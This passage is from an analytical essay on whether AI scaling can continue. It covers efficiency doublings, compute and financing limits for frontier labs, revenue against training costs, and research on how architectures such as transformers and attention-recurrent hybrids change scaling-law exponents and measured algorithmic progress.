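Hao and Merrill's model takes chip prices and training methods as given, whereas Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, focuses on them. Lu distinguishes the number of operations that a scaling law requires from the electricity, time and hardware needed to carry them out. The number of operations depends only on the loss that the company wants to reach. The resources needed equal that number divided by efficiency, which covers chips, lower-precision arithmetic, architecture and the software that keeps the processors busy.

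If efficiency doubles $r$ times a year and the company uses the same physical resources every year, the reducible loss after $t$ years, as a share of its starting value, is

$$X(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{rt} - 1}{r\ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the compute exponent of the scaling law. The expression in brackets is the total compute accumulated so far, counted in units of the first year's supply.

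With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 and no gain in efficiency, ten years of constant effort would cut the reducible loss by 31 percent, and halving it would take almost 90 years. If efficiency doubled every two years, halving it would take ten years. Hao and Merrill assume that efficiency grows each year by a factor of 1.37 from better chips and a further factor of three from better methods. At that pace, halving the reducible loss would take about three and a half years.

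The argument is partly arithmetic, since each halving of the reducible loss takes about six and a half doublings of compute. Those doublings could come from larger budgets as well as from efficiency, as Lu acknowledges, so saying that progress "requires" efficiency gains is too strong while budgets are still growing quickly, but fair once they stop growing.

How fast efficiency doubles is also uncertain. Lu cites one estimate of a doubling every 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall in two years in the price of running models at the level of GPT-3.5, which is about four doublings a year. The two figures measure different things. A fall in the price of running models at a fixed level of ability doesn't reduce the cost of training a model at a new level by the same amount, and the fourth premise is about training at a new level.

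### How much room chips and power leave

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would have cost about $700 million. If spending on the largest run grew by a factor of 3.6 each year from there, it would pass $30 billion in 2028. There is little public data on the size of closed models since early 2025, so outsiders can't be sure the trend has continued.

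The labs' total computing power has grown. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew about fourfold a year. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. However, a company can use it for many training runs and to serve customers in between.

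This growth outpaced the supply of chips because the labs were taking a rising share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. The rest served other AI companies and cloud customers, or ran tasks such as choosing which posts and adverts to show people.

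The leading AI companies can't keep taking a larger share of the world's computing power indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leaders start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, so they reach about 80 percent within five years. The supply may be growing more slowly than the illustration assumes. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. If growth in the total supply settled at 2.5 times a year, the two companies would reach 80 percent in about three years.

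After that, training runs could keep growing fourfold only if the whole industry did. Chips improve too slowly to provide most of that growth, so capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically by then. But Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a consensus among financial analysts that the large cloud companies will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same every year to 2030. With flat spending, the capacity added each year would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, by about a third a year.

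A slowdown of this kind would come from limits on supply and the size of the economy, and it could arrive while larger runs were still worth their cost. There were signs of this in 2026. The price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent by May, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. A company with more customers than it can serve probably still has profitable uses for its chips. But serving customers is a different use from training a larger model, and the shortage makes training more expensive because the company gives up more revenue for each chip it takes away from paying customers.

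### Who is lending the money

Investors were still willing to finance the growth in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

The loan terms show how much lenders trusted Anthropic's future income. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, guaranteed about $30 billion of the debt for them and would cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of this debt paid 5.75 percent interest. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without the guarantee, but wanted 8.5 percent, partly because they would be repaid last. Financing was available at this scale mainly because a more established company took on part of the risk.

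The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have less spare cash than they used to. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and found that their capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year while the cash from their operations was growing by 23 percent. At those rates, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow (what remains after capital spending) had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. All five companies were still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But they would have to fund further growth at that pace from savings, loans or new shares, so it would depend on what investors believe.

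### Whether revenue is catching up

In November 2026, the panel of a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years concluded that frontier models cost too much to train and that scaling was running short of good new data. It saw no sign of AI's effect in statistics for the whole economy or in what companies earn, and judged that the technology was "not yet paying its way", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

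Vanguard puts the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $777 billion, while the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. These figures overstate the gap, because the equipment lasts for years and some of it has other uses. Spread over five years, the length of Anthropic's chip lease, $777 billion comes to about $155 billion a year. Revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and equipment from earlier years, so it could cover all these costs only if it kept growing.

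So far, revenue has grown at least as fast as spending on compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute grew about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If training budgets can grow in step with revenue, the two companies were not moving towards the economic limit and may have been moving away from it.

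Anthropic's accounts show the change most clearly. According to Epoch AI, in December 2025 the company optimistically projected a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implied costs of more than twice its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $974 million.

The third quarter was less encouraging. Revenue reached $16.95 billion, over 12 times the figure a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But growth slowed, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of compute that the company rented on short terms. Either side can use this figure, because a company pays heavily for capacity when it expects to sell or use it, but the bill wiped out Anthropic's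 profit. Anthropic had also committed to $895 billion of future compute purchases, about 13 times its annualized revenue.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in October and November 2026, as investors worried about financing and returns on the spending. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, which could slow training. They are much weaker evidence of whether the next model would earn back its cost.

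Revenue doesn't directly show when larger training runs stop paying, because it can grow for other reasons. You and Bye expect that even if models stopped improving, revenue would keep rising for a while as more people and companies adopted the existing ones. Some of the growth in 2026 also came from coding agents becoming useful enough to pass a threshold, which may be due as much to reinforcement learning as to pretraining. Finding the limit would require knowing how much less a company would have earned with a smaller model, and no company has published an estimate.

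The table gives a rough idea of the timing by multiplying the estimated cost of the Grok 4 run by 3.6 each year. The last column shows the yearly revenue of which that cost would be 30 percent, the highest share the profit model allows unless demand accelerates. This column assumes that each model is sold for one year.

| Middle of the year | Cost of the largest run | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
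| 2025 | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 2026 | $2.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 2027 | $9.3 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $34 billion | $110 billion |
| 2029 | $124 billion | $410 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, enough to pay for the 2027 run but not the 2028 run. If revenue grew by 50 percent a year, it would reach about $150 billion in mid-2028 and $220 billion in mid-2029, and the largest run would pass the economic limit between those dates. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would stay far above the cost of the largest run, but the leading labs' revenue would equal the world economy in about six years. The true limit would arrive somewhat earlier than the table implies, because a company also pays for experiments, failed runs and researchers, and spends a large part of its revenue on running the model for customers.

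## What a new architecture can change in a scaling law

If larger training runs stop being worthwhile, a company could instead look for a better design, which can move the loss curve according to the fifth premise. How much that would help depends on whether the design lowers the coefficient, raises the exponent or lowers the floor of the scaling law.

### Three designs with the same loss at 10^22 operations

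In an invented example, an existing design has a floor of 1.70 and a reducible loss of 0.40 at 10^22 operations. Its reducible loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.15. Three new designs each lower the total loss at 10^22 operations from 2.10 to 2.02. One has a 20 percent smaller coefficient, one has an exponent of 0.20, and one has a floor of 1.62.

| Design | Loss at 10^20 | Loss at 10^22 | Loss at 10^28 | Unlimited compute |
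|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Smaller coefficient | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.74 | 1.70 |
| Higher exponent | 2.50 | 2.02 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| Lower floor | 2.42 | 2.02 | 1.67 | 1.62 |

At 10^22 operations, a smaller coefficient, a higher exponent and a lower floor each give an efficiency gain of 4.4 times, meaning the existing design would need 4.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss of 2.02. At 10^28 operations, the gain is still 4.4 times for the smaller coefficient, but it is 440 times for the higher exponent. The existing design can't match the lower-floor design with any amount of compute, because a loss of 1.67 is below the existing design's floor.

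With a smaller coefficient, the company gets results that would otherwise take 4.4 times as much compute, but halving the reducible loss again still takes a hundred times the compute. A higher exponent reduces the compute needed for each later halving (a factor of 32 instead of 100), and a lower floor leaves more loss to remove. Only a higher exponent or a lower floor changes the long-run outlook, although researchers could keep progress going for as long as they kept finding ways to make the coefficient smaller.

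A fitted floor can include errors that a particular design makes at any scale, such as those of a model that can't use text from far enough back. A new architecture can lower the floor by removing these errors, but it can't change how unpredictable the text is.

The design with the steeper scaling curve does no better than the existing one at 10^20 operations, so a researcher who tested it only at that scale would see no reason to adopt it.

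### The switch from recurrent networks to transformers

The transformer is the best-studied case of a higher exponent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

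| Modern component | Efficiency gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| AdamW, an algorithm for adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linear function inside the layers | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

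Even these modest gains don't multiply. The researchers built a "retro" transformer that combined the older positions, rescaling, non-linear function and schedule. Based on the individual results, the modern version should have been about 3.5 times more efficient, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient. Removing one part from a system built around it exaggerates how much that part contributed. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

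They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether any gains grew with scale. The older design was an LSTM, the standard recurrent network for text before 2017. They tuned the learning rate for each design, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses, and fitted a power law to the best losses at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

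At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed six to eight times as much compute as the modern transformer, depending on the version of the paper. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 26 to 28 times as much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) places these two points at about 10^15 and 10^17 operations. The gain extrapolated to the compute used for the first transformer in 2017 is about 91 times.

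The growth follows from the exponents. Suppose the old design has exponent $a$ and coefficient $K_1$, and the new one has exponent $b$ and coefficient $K_2$. They reach the same reducible loss when

$$K_1 C_{\text{old}}^{-a} = K_2 C_{\text{new}}^{-b}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} \propto C_{\text{old}}^{\,1-a/b}.$$

With scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for the LSTM and 1,700 times as much for the transformer. The transformer's gain, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own at the same loss, grows as the 0.28 power of the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by 1.9.

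The modern and retro transformers have nearly the same exponent. Taken literally, the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would multiply the modern version's advantage by only 2.7 over ten tenfold increases. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in exponent between the two algorithms for adjusting the parameters. In these experiments, design changes to the transformer after 2017 mostly lowered the coefficient.

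### How much of the gain depends on scale

The gains from two changes grew strongly with scale. One was the move to transformers. The other, which involved no new architecture, was the move from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data to the Chinchilla recipe. Kaplan's recipe adds training text too slowly as budgets grow, so a larger run wastes a larger share of its compute. By Gundlach's formula, the two recipes are almost equally efficient at 10^20 operations, but the Chinchilla recipe is about seven times more efficient at 10^23 and over a hundred times more efficient at 10^26.

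Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 21,400-fold total efficiency gain over an LSTM from 2017 to 2025. They attribute a factor of 846 to the transformer and nearly 10 to the Chinchilla recipe, which leaves about 2.5 for everything else they included. The first two changes depend on scale and together account for 91 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. Forethought notes that if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, the same improvements would have produced only a 155-fold gain.

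The totals are much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2025 extends the curves by a factor of around a million. For 2012 to 2023, one version of the paper gives a total gain of 6,930 times and another gives 3,360. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10^16 operations fixed, the 3,360 figure ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

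The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Its training signal reached back only 32 tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that a better set-up could narrow the gap or even change its exponent. Earlier studies they cite disagree with one another. One found that transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs in speech models, while another found little difference in how translation-style designs scaled with data, even when some contained LSTM layers.

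The measured efficiency gain from the transformer also depends on what it is compared with. Transformers that get larger every year but are otherwise unchanged become more efficient relative to an LSTM, but not relative to the previous year's transformer. A company that already uses transformers can't repeat the switch from LSTMs, so it can learn little from the historical gain about how much the next architecture would help.

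The later switch to mixture-of-experts models may resemble the switch to transformers, with a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers, based on other researchers' work. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 times at 10^22 operations and the other of 20 times at 10^20. The gain grew with compute in both studies, but at different rates.

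### Attention mixed with recurrent layers

The strongest test of a newer design comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the institute's transformer, Olmo 3, with a hybrid in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on up to 6 trillion tokens.

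The recurrent layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet. Each layer keeps a table of numbers that stays the same size however long the text is. For every token, the layer shrinks every number in the table slightly, partly erases what it has stored for similar tokens, and adds new information. These updates are simple enough that the hardware can process many tokens in parallel during training, which wasn't possible with older recurrent networks.

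Attention and recurrence have opposite weaknesses. A transformer can look up any earlier token but has trouble following a long chain of changes, such as a program that keeps swapping the values of its variables. A recurrent network follows the changes well but can't store an unlimited list. Merrill and colleagues tested small models on both skills and on a task that combines them, where the model has to follow a series of swaps and then look up an entry in a list. These are the scores on the longest versions:

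| Task | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following 128 changes | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking up one of 128 entries | 96% | 68% | 100% |
| Both, with 128 swaps | 54% | 64% | 100% |

Guessing gives 50 percent on the last task, so the transformer had barely learned it.

In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens. It reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 49 percent fewer. The models use almost the same compute per token, so the hybrid was about 1.5 times as efficient on web text and about twice as efficient on MMLU. At the end of pretraining, it was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code and general question answering. It overtook Olmo 3 on code and general question answering after a further stage of training, but the team had changed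 some of the data and settings for that stage, so the architecture may not explain all of the improvement.

A single pair of models can't show which number in the scaling law has changed. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained seven sizes of each design, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on five amounts of text each. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the average loss on 11 collections of text:

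| Design | Floor (95% range) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 (1.11 to 1.87) | 108.8 / N^0.25 | 83.5 / D^0.21 |
| Hybrid | 1.60 (1.25 to 1.72) | 71.1 / N^0.23 | 81.7 / D^0.22 |
| Recurrent only | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.75) | 36.2 / N^0.18 | 102.7 / D^0.23 |

The ranges were too wide to show a statistical difference between the exponents of the hybrid and the transformer. The researchers then fixed all the exponents at 0.22 and refitted the other parameters. This gave clearly different data coefficients, 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With an exponent of 0.22, that 12 percent reduction lowers the loss about as much as training the transformer on 1.8 times as much text, if everything else is equal.

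Everything else may not be equal, because the order of the floors differed between the two fits. The hybrid's floor was lower in the first fit, but with fixed exponents the transformer's was lower, at 1.55 compared with 1.58, with overlapping ranges. Merrill and colleagues conclude that they have no clear evidence that architecture affects the floor, and they suspect that the first result was an artifact.

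For large runs, this uncertainty matters more than the coefficient. At 10^22 operations, the hybrid's predicted loss is lower under both sets of numbers, by 0.04 or 0.02. At 10^28 operations, the hybrid's is still 0.04 lower under the first set, but the transformer's is 0.02 lower under the second, because the transformer's lower loss floor outweighs the hybrid's better use of data. Neither prediction is very reliable so far beyond the experiments, since the fitted law was already off by 0.03 for a 32-billion-parameter transformer, about as much as the measured difference in loss between the two 7-billion-parameter models.

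The team's projection that the hybrid's advantage will grow with model size is just as uncertain. They expect a transformer to need 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. But the range for the larger size is 0.7 to 5.8, so the hybrid might need more tokens than the transformer.

### When greater expressive power would lower the floor

Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why being able to follow a chain of swaps should help a model predict ordinary text. As in the theory by Zou and colleagues, a model learns common tasks before rare ones. Merrill and colleagues also assume that a given architecture can't properly express some share $\varepsilon$ of these tasks. For example, a transformer might not be able to represent a general rule for following swaps, but it could still memorize the most common sequences.

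Memorizing has two possible costs, which affect the scaling law differently. If the model needs more examples or parameters but eventually does as well as it would with the rule, the coefficients are larger and the floor stays the same. If there are always new cases that it gets wrong, the floor rises too. In the theory, the floor is

$$L_\infty = L_0 - (1-\varepsilon)\Delta - \varepsilon\Delta'.$$

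$L_0$ is the loss on a task before the model learns it. Learning lowers that loss by $\Delta$ if the architecture can express the task and by $\Delta'$ if it can't. Suppose $L_0$ is 5, and learning lowers the loss to 1.5 on expressible tasks and to 2.5 at best on inexpressible ones. If 10 percent of tasks are inexpressible, the floor on average loss is 1.60. An architecture that cut this share to 5 percent would lower the floor to 1.55. If both architectures could eventually reach 1.5 on every task, the floor would be 1.50 for both.

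The exponent doesn't change in either case, because in this theory it depends only on how quickly tasks become rarer. The measurements seem to fit the version in which the model eventually learns inexpressible tasks fully, but needs more text, not more parameters, to do so. If so, the hybrid's advantage in loss would eventually disappear as models grew.

One of the team's own experiments casts doubt on the theory. Gated DeltaNet can follow long chains of changes only if its updates can reverse the sign of a stored number as well as shrink it. When the researchers removed sign reversal, the hybrid's score on following 128 changes fell from 100 to 36 percent. But hybrids with and without sign reversal had very similar scaling curves on ordinary text. The hybrid's better use of data may therefore have another cause, such as more stable training.

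### The hypothesis that exponents are fixed

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that details of architecture and data can change only the coefficients in today's language models. They trace each exponent to a general mechanism:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

Here $L_0$ is the floor, $\tau$ is training time (adjusted for the size of each step), $m$ is the width of the network and $\ell$ is its number of layers. The training-time penalty comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As predictions become more confident and accurate, the training signal weakens, which slows learning. The width penalty exists because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. The depth penalty exists because many layers make similar small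 corrections, and adding layers averages out their errors.

The usual scaling law follows from these terms. A model of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, and the loss is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion. The number of parameters $N$ then grows as the cube of the width, so a penalty of $1/m$ becomes $1/N^{1/3}$. If training time is proportional to the amount of text $D$, the data penalty is $1/D^{1/3}$. Parameters and text should each grow as the square root of compute $C$, so the reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times the compute.

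If the hypothesis is right, no adjustment to the transformer will change that factor of 64. Researchers could still lower the coefficient, but each halving of the reducible loss would require a 64-fold gain from compute and better methods combined. Liu and Gore expect this to hold for mixtures of experts and for looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. They leave open whether a more radical change could produce different exponents.

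Their formula fits the Chinchilla data well. The predicted exponent of 0.167 lies between the original estimate of 0.155 and the corrected 0.178. But they excluded some runs with too little training, and a good fit with fixed exponents shows only that those exponents are possible. Other transformers had lower exponents than predicted. Gundlach's had an exponent of 0.093, and the hybrid study's value of 0.22 for both parameters and data implies 0.11 for compute. Liu and Gore argue that models early in training can follow different laws, which might explain the result for Gundlach's tiny models. This explanation is less convincing for the hybrid study, where most models trained on at least 20 tokens per parameter.

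Some evidence also conflicts with the claim that data doesn't matter. Liu and Gore support their view by citing Barkeshli and colleagues, who found scaling laws in data without a power-law structure. But in the same paper, Barkeshli and colleagues reported that the exponents changed steadily as the training text became simpler.

Three months later, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) directly challenged the part about architecture. The team increased the exponent by making models grow during training, for instance by starting with a few loops through the same layers and adding more. A model that grew to 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 2020, on a set of benchmarks called CORE with about a twentieth of the compute. Its advantage increased with scale. Some of that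 20-fold gain may come from six years of better data and training methods, so the change in exponent is more relevant. The team also found a smaller change in exponent when they fed a rescaled copy of an earlier block's output back into an ordinary transformer.

Architecture can clearly change the exponent outside natural language. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reports that, for networks that predict the forces between atoms, the exponents for parameters, data and compute all change when the design ensures that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. On artificial languages with a nested structure, convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring symbols step by step, improve faster with scale than transformers do. In both cases, the design matches a known structure in the data. Researchers don't have such a precise description of natural language, which may be why comparable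 improvements are harder to find there.

### Removing obstacles to larger runs

All of these comparisons measure how efficiently a design uses compute. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues that the main purpose of architecture research is instead to remove whatever prevents a model from growing further. A smooth scaling law appears only when nothing in the design, data or training process limits the model. Millidge presents this as a practitioner's view and supports it with examples from the history of the field.

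A residual connection adds each layer's output to a running total instead of passing on only the output. Without it, a signal that shrinks by 10 percent at every layer would keep less than 0.003 percent of its strength after 100 layers, and one that grows by 10 percent would become almost 14,000 times stronger. Either change makes a deep network nearly impossible to train. Mixtures of experts can have more parameters than ordinary transformers because they use only a small part of the model for each token. The largest mixtures have about 10 trillion parameters, while the largest ordinary transformers have hundreds of billions.

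Some of these changes look almost useless in small experiments. In large models, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens can become so extreme that training turns unstable. QK norm prevents this by rescaling the query and key vectors used to compute the scores. Millidge says that it hardly affects the loss of a small model but is vital for training a large one. An experiment with 3.6 million parameters, like Gundlach's, would probably show an efficiency gain of about 1x, meaning almost no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues point out that several changes with small measured gains made training much more stable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found modest efficiency gains from better models. They think the research behind those models mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable.

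This account also suggests why a new design might appear to raise the exponent. According to Millidge, obstacles usually start as small inefficiencies that get worse as a model grows. They would flatten the old design's curve, and removing them would restore the steeper slope. The LSTM's low exponent may partly reflect such an obstacle, since information and training signals fade as they pass through a long text. Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that if a design can't represent some important pattern at all, a larger model will help only weakly or not at all, much as in the hybrid theory where the floor rises.

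If Millidge is right, new architectures are more a reason to pay for large training runs than a substitute for them. In Hao and Merrill's profit model, the most profitable training budget is a share of revenue proportional to the scaling law's exponent. An architecture that steepened the curve by raising the exponent for parameters and data from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the maximum share from 30 to 40 percent.

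## How much past progress came from architecture, data and training methods

New architectures, better training text and better training methods can all get more out of the same compute, and most estimates of past progress count the three together. The form a return to "architectures and ideas" would take depends on which of them produced the gains.

### How researchers measure an efficiency gain

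Researchers measure an efficiency gain by choosing a level of performance, either a loss or a benchmark score, and dividing the compute the old methods would need to reach it by the compute the new methods used.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how to calculate an efficiency gain. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, according to their scaling curve. The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3.

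Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. In the example, it grew tenfold in a year because the run used three times as much compute and better methods made that compute 3.3 times as efficient.

For this comparison, the company extends a curve fitted to smaller runs instead of training a model with the old methods at 10^26 operations. The estimated gain is therefore accurate only if the curve still holds at that scale.

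Outsiders usually know only roughly when a model came out and how well it does on benchmarks, and they guess how much compute it took. They credit any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. The efficiency gain they calculate is therefore a residual, which includes the effects of architecture, cleaner text, better tuning, imitation of a stronger model and any mistake in the compute estimate. If they thought the 2026 run had used 6 × 10^25 operations, twice the true amount, they would calculate a gain of 1.7 instead of 3.3.

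The gain also depends on the size of the run. Suppose Davidson's company instead uses its 2026 methods to train a model on only 10^25 operations, the 2025 budget, and the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it. The gain is now 2.5, because some of the new methods work better in larger runs. This is the relevant figure for what happens once training runs stop growing. Davidson guesses that when people in the industry talk of tenfold yearly gains, they mean the gain measured at the larger 2026 budget.

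The choice of starting model can change the answer even more. Suppose the first model to reach some benchmark score used 10^26 operations, although a rival's methods could have reached it with a quarter of that. A year later, a third company gets the same score with 5 × 10^24. Efficiency rose 20-fold relative to the first model but fivefold relative to the rival's methods, because the first model used four times as many operations as necessary.

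### Yearly estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The best-known figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, almost a threefold gain each year. By its analysis, growth in compute contributed even more to performance over that period than better methods did.

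*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated progress at about sixfold a year. It measured ability instead of loss, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The change of measure may explain part of the difference, because a company that trains on text resembling exam questions will raise its benchmark scores by more than it lowers its loss on ordinary text.

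Estimates are much higher when they measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A LessWrong post from December 2025, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that it might fall 60-fold a year. One objection was that the estimate started from models such as Grok, which may have used a lot of compute for what they could do, like the first model in the example above. At three levels of ability that don't include those models, the yearly gain was still 16- to 26-fold.

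A commenter found that range plausible, perhaps slightly high, as a measure of benchmark costs, but thought it overstated real progress. Later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or on their questions, and to have had reasoning training.

Epoch AI reviewed the estimates for pretraining and found that their error bars together ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some trend lines, fitted to only a few AI models, gave implausible gains of 30,000-fold a year. One of the more elaborate statistical models assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

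OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year between the two models. Its best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Most of the estimates behind this guess largely leave out reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it.

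Similar estimates of progress do not always measure the same thing. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes compares three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they describe three different things. Two concern training, and Byrnes considers both misleading, for different reasons. The third concerns the cost of running open models, where efficiency rose about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Byrnes accepts this estimate but attributes the gain mostly to distillation, in which a company trains a small "mini" model to imitate a large one.

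### The case that data did most of the work

Distillation is largely a change in training data, since a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A company at the frontier can distil its own larger models into cheaper ones, but somebody has to train the strongest model first. High catch-up rates are therefore weak evidence of how cheaply a company could train a model better than any that exists.

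There is a more general argument for data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and has newer forms of attention, but it is still recognizably a transformer, and it is hard to see how these changes could produce a millionfold gain.

Epoch AI thinks most of the gain may have come from better data, and credits the strongest version of this view to Beren Millidge. Companies have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, chosen for the tasks they want models to do. They also pay a great deal for it, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

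The other possible explanation is that a few changes, such as the switch to transformers, brought larger gains as training runs grew, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Epoch AI suspects that both explanations are partly right but isn't sure that together they account for all the measured progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

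### An experiment with old recipes and new text

Patel and Han tested the two explanations by training models themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and cover architecture, initial parameter values, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and other settings. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a set of pages that trained filters selected as the most useful from scrapes of the whole web.

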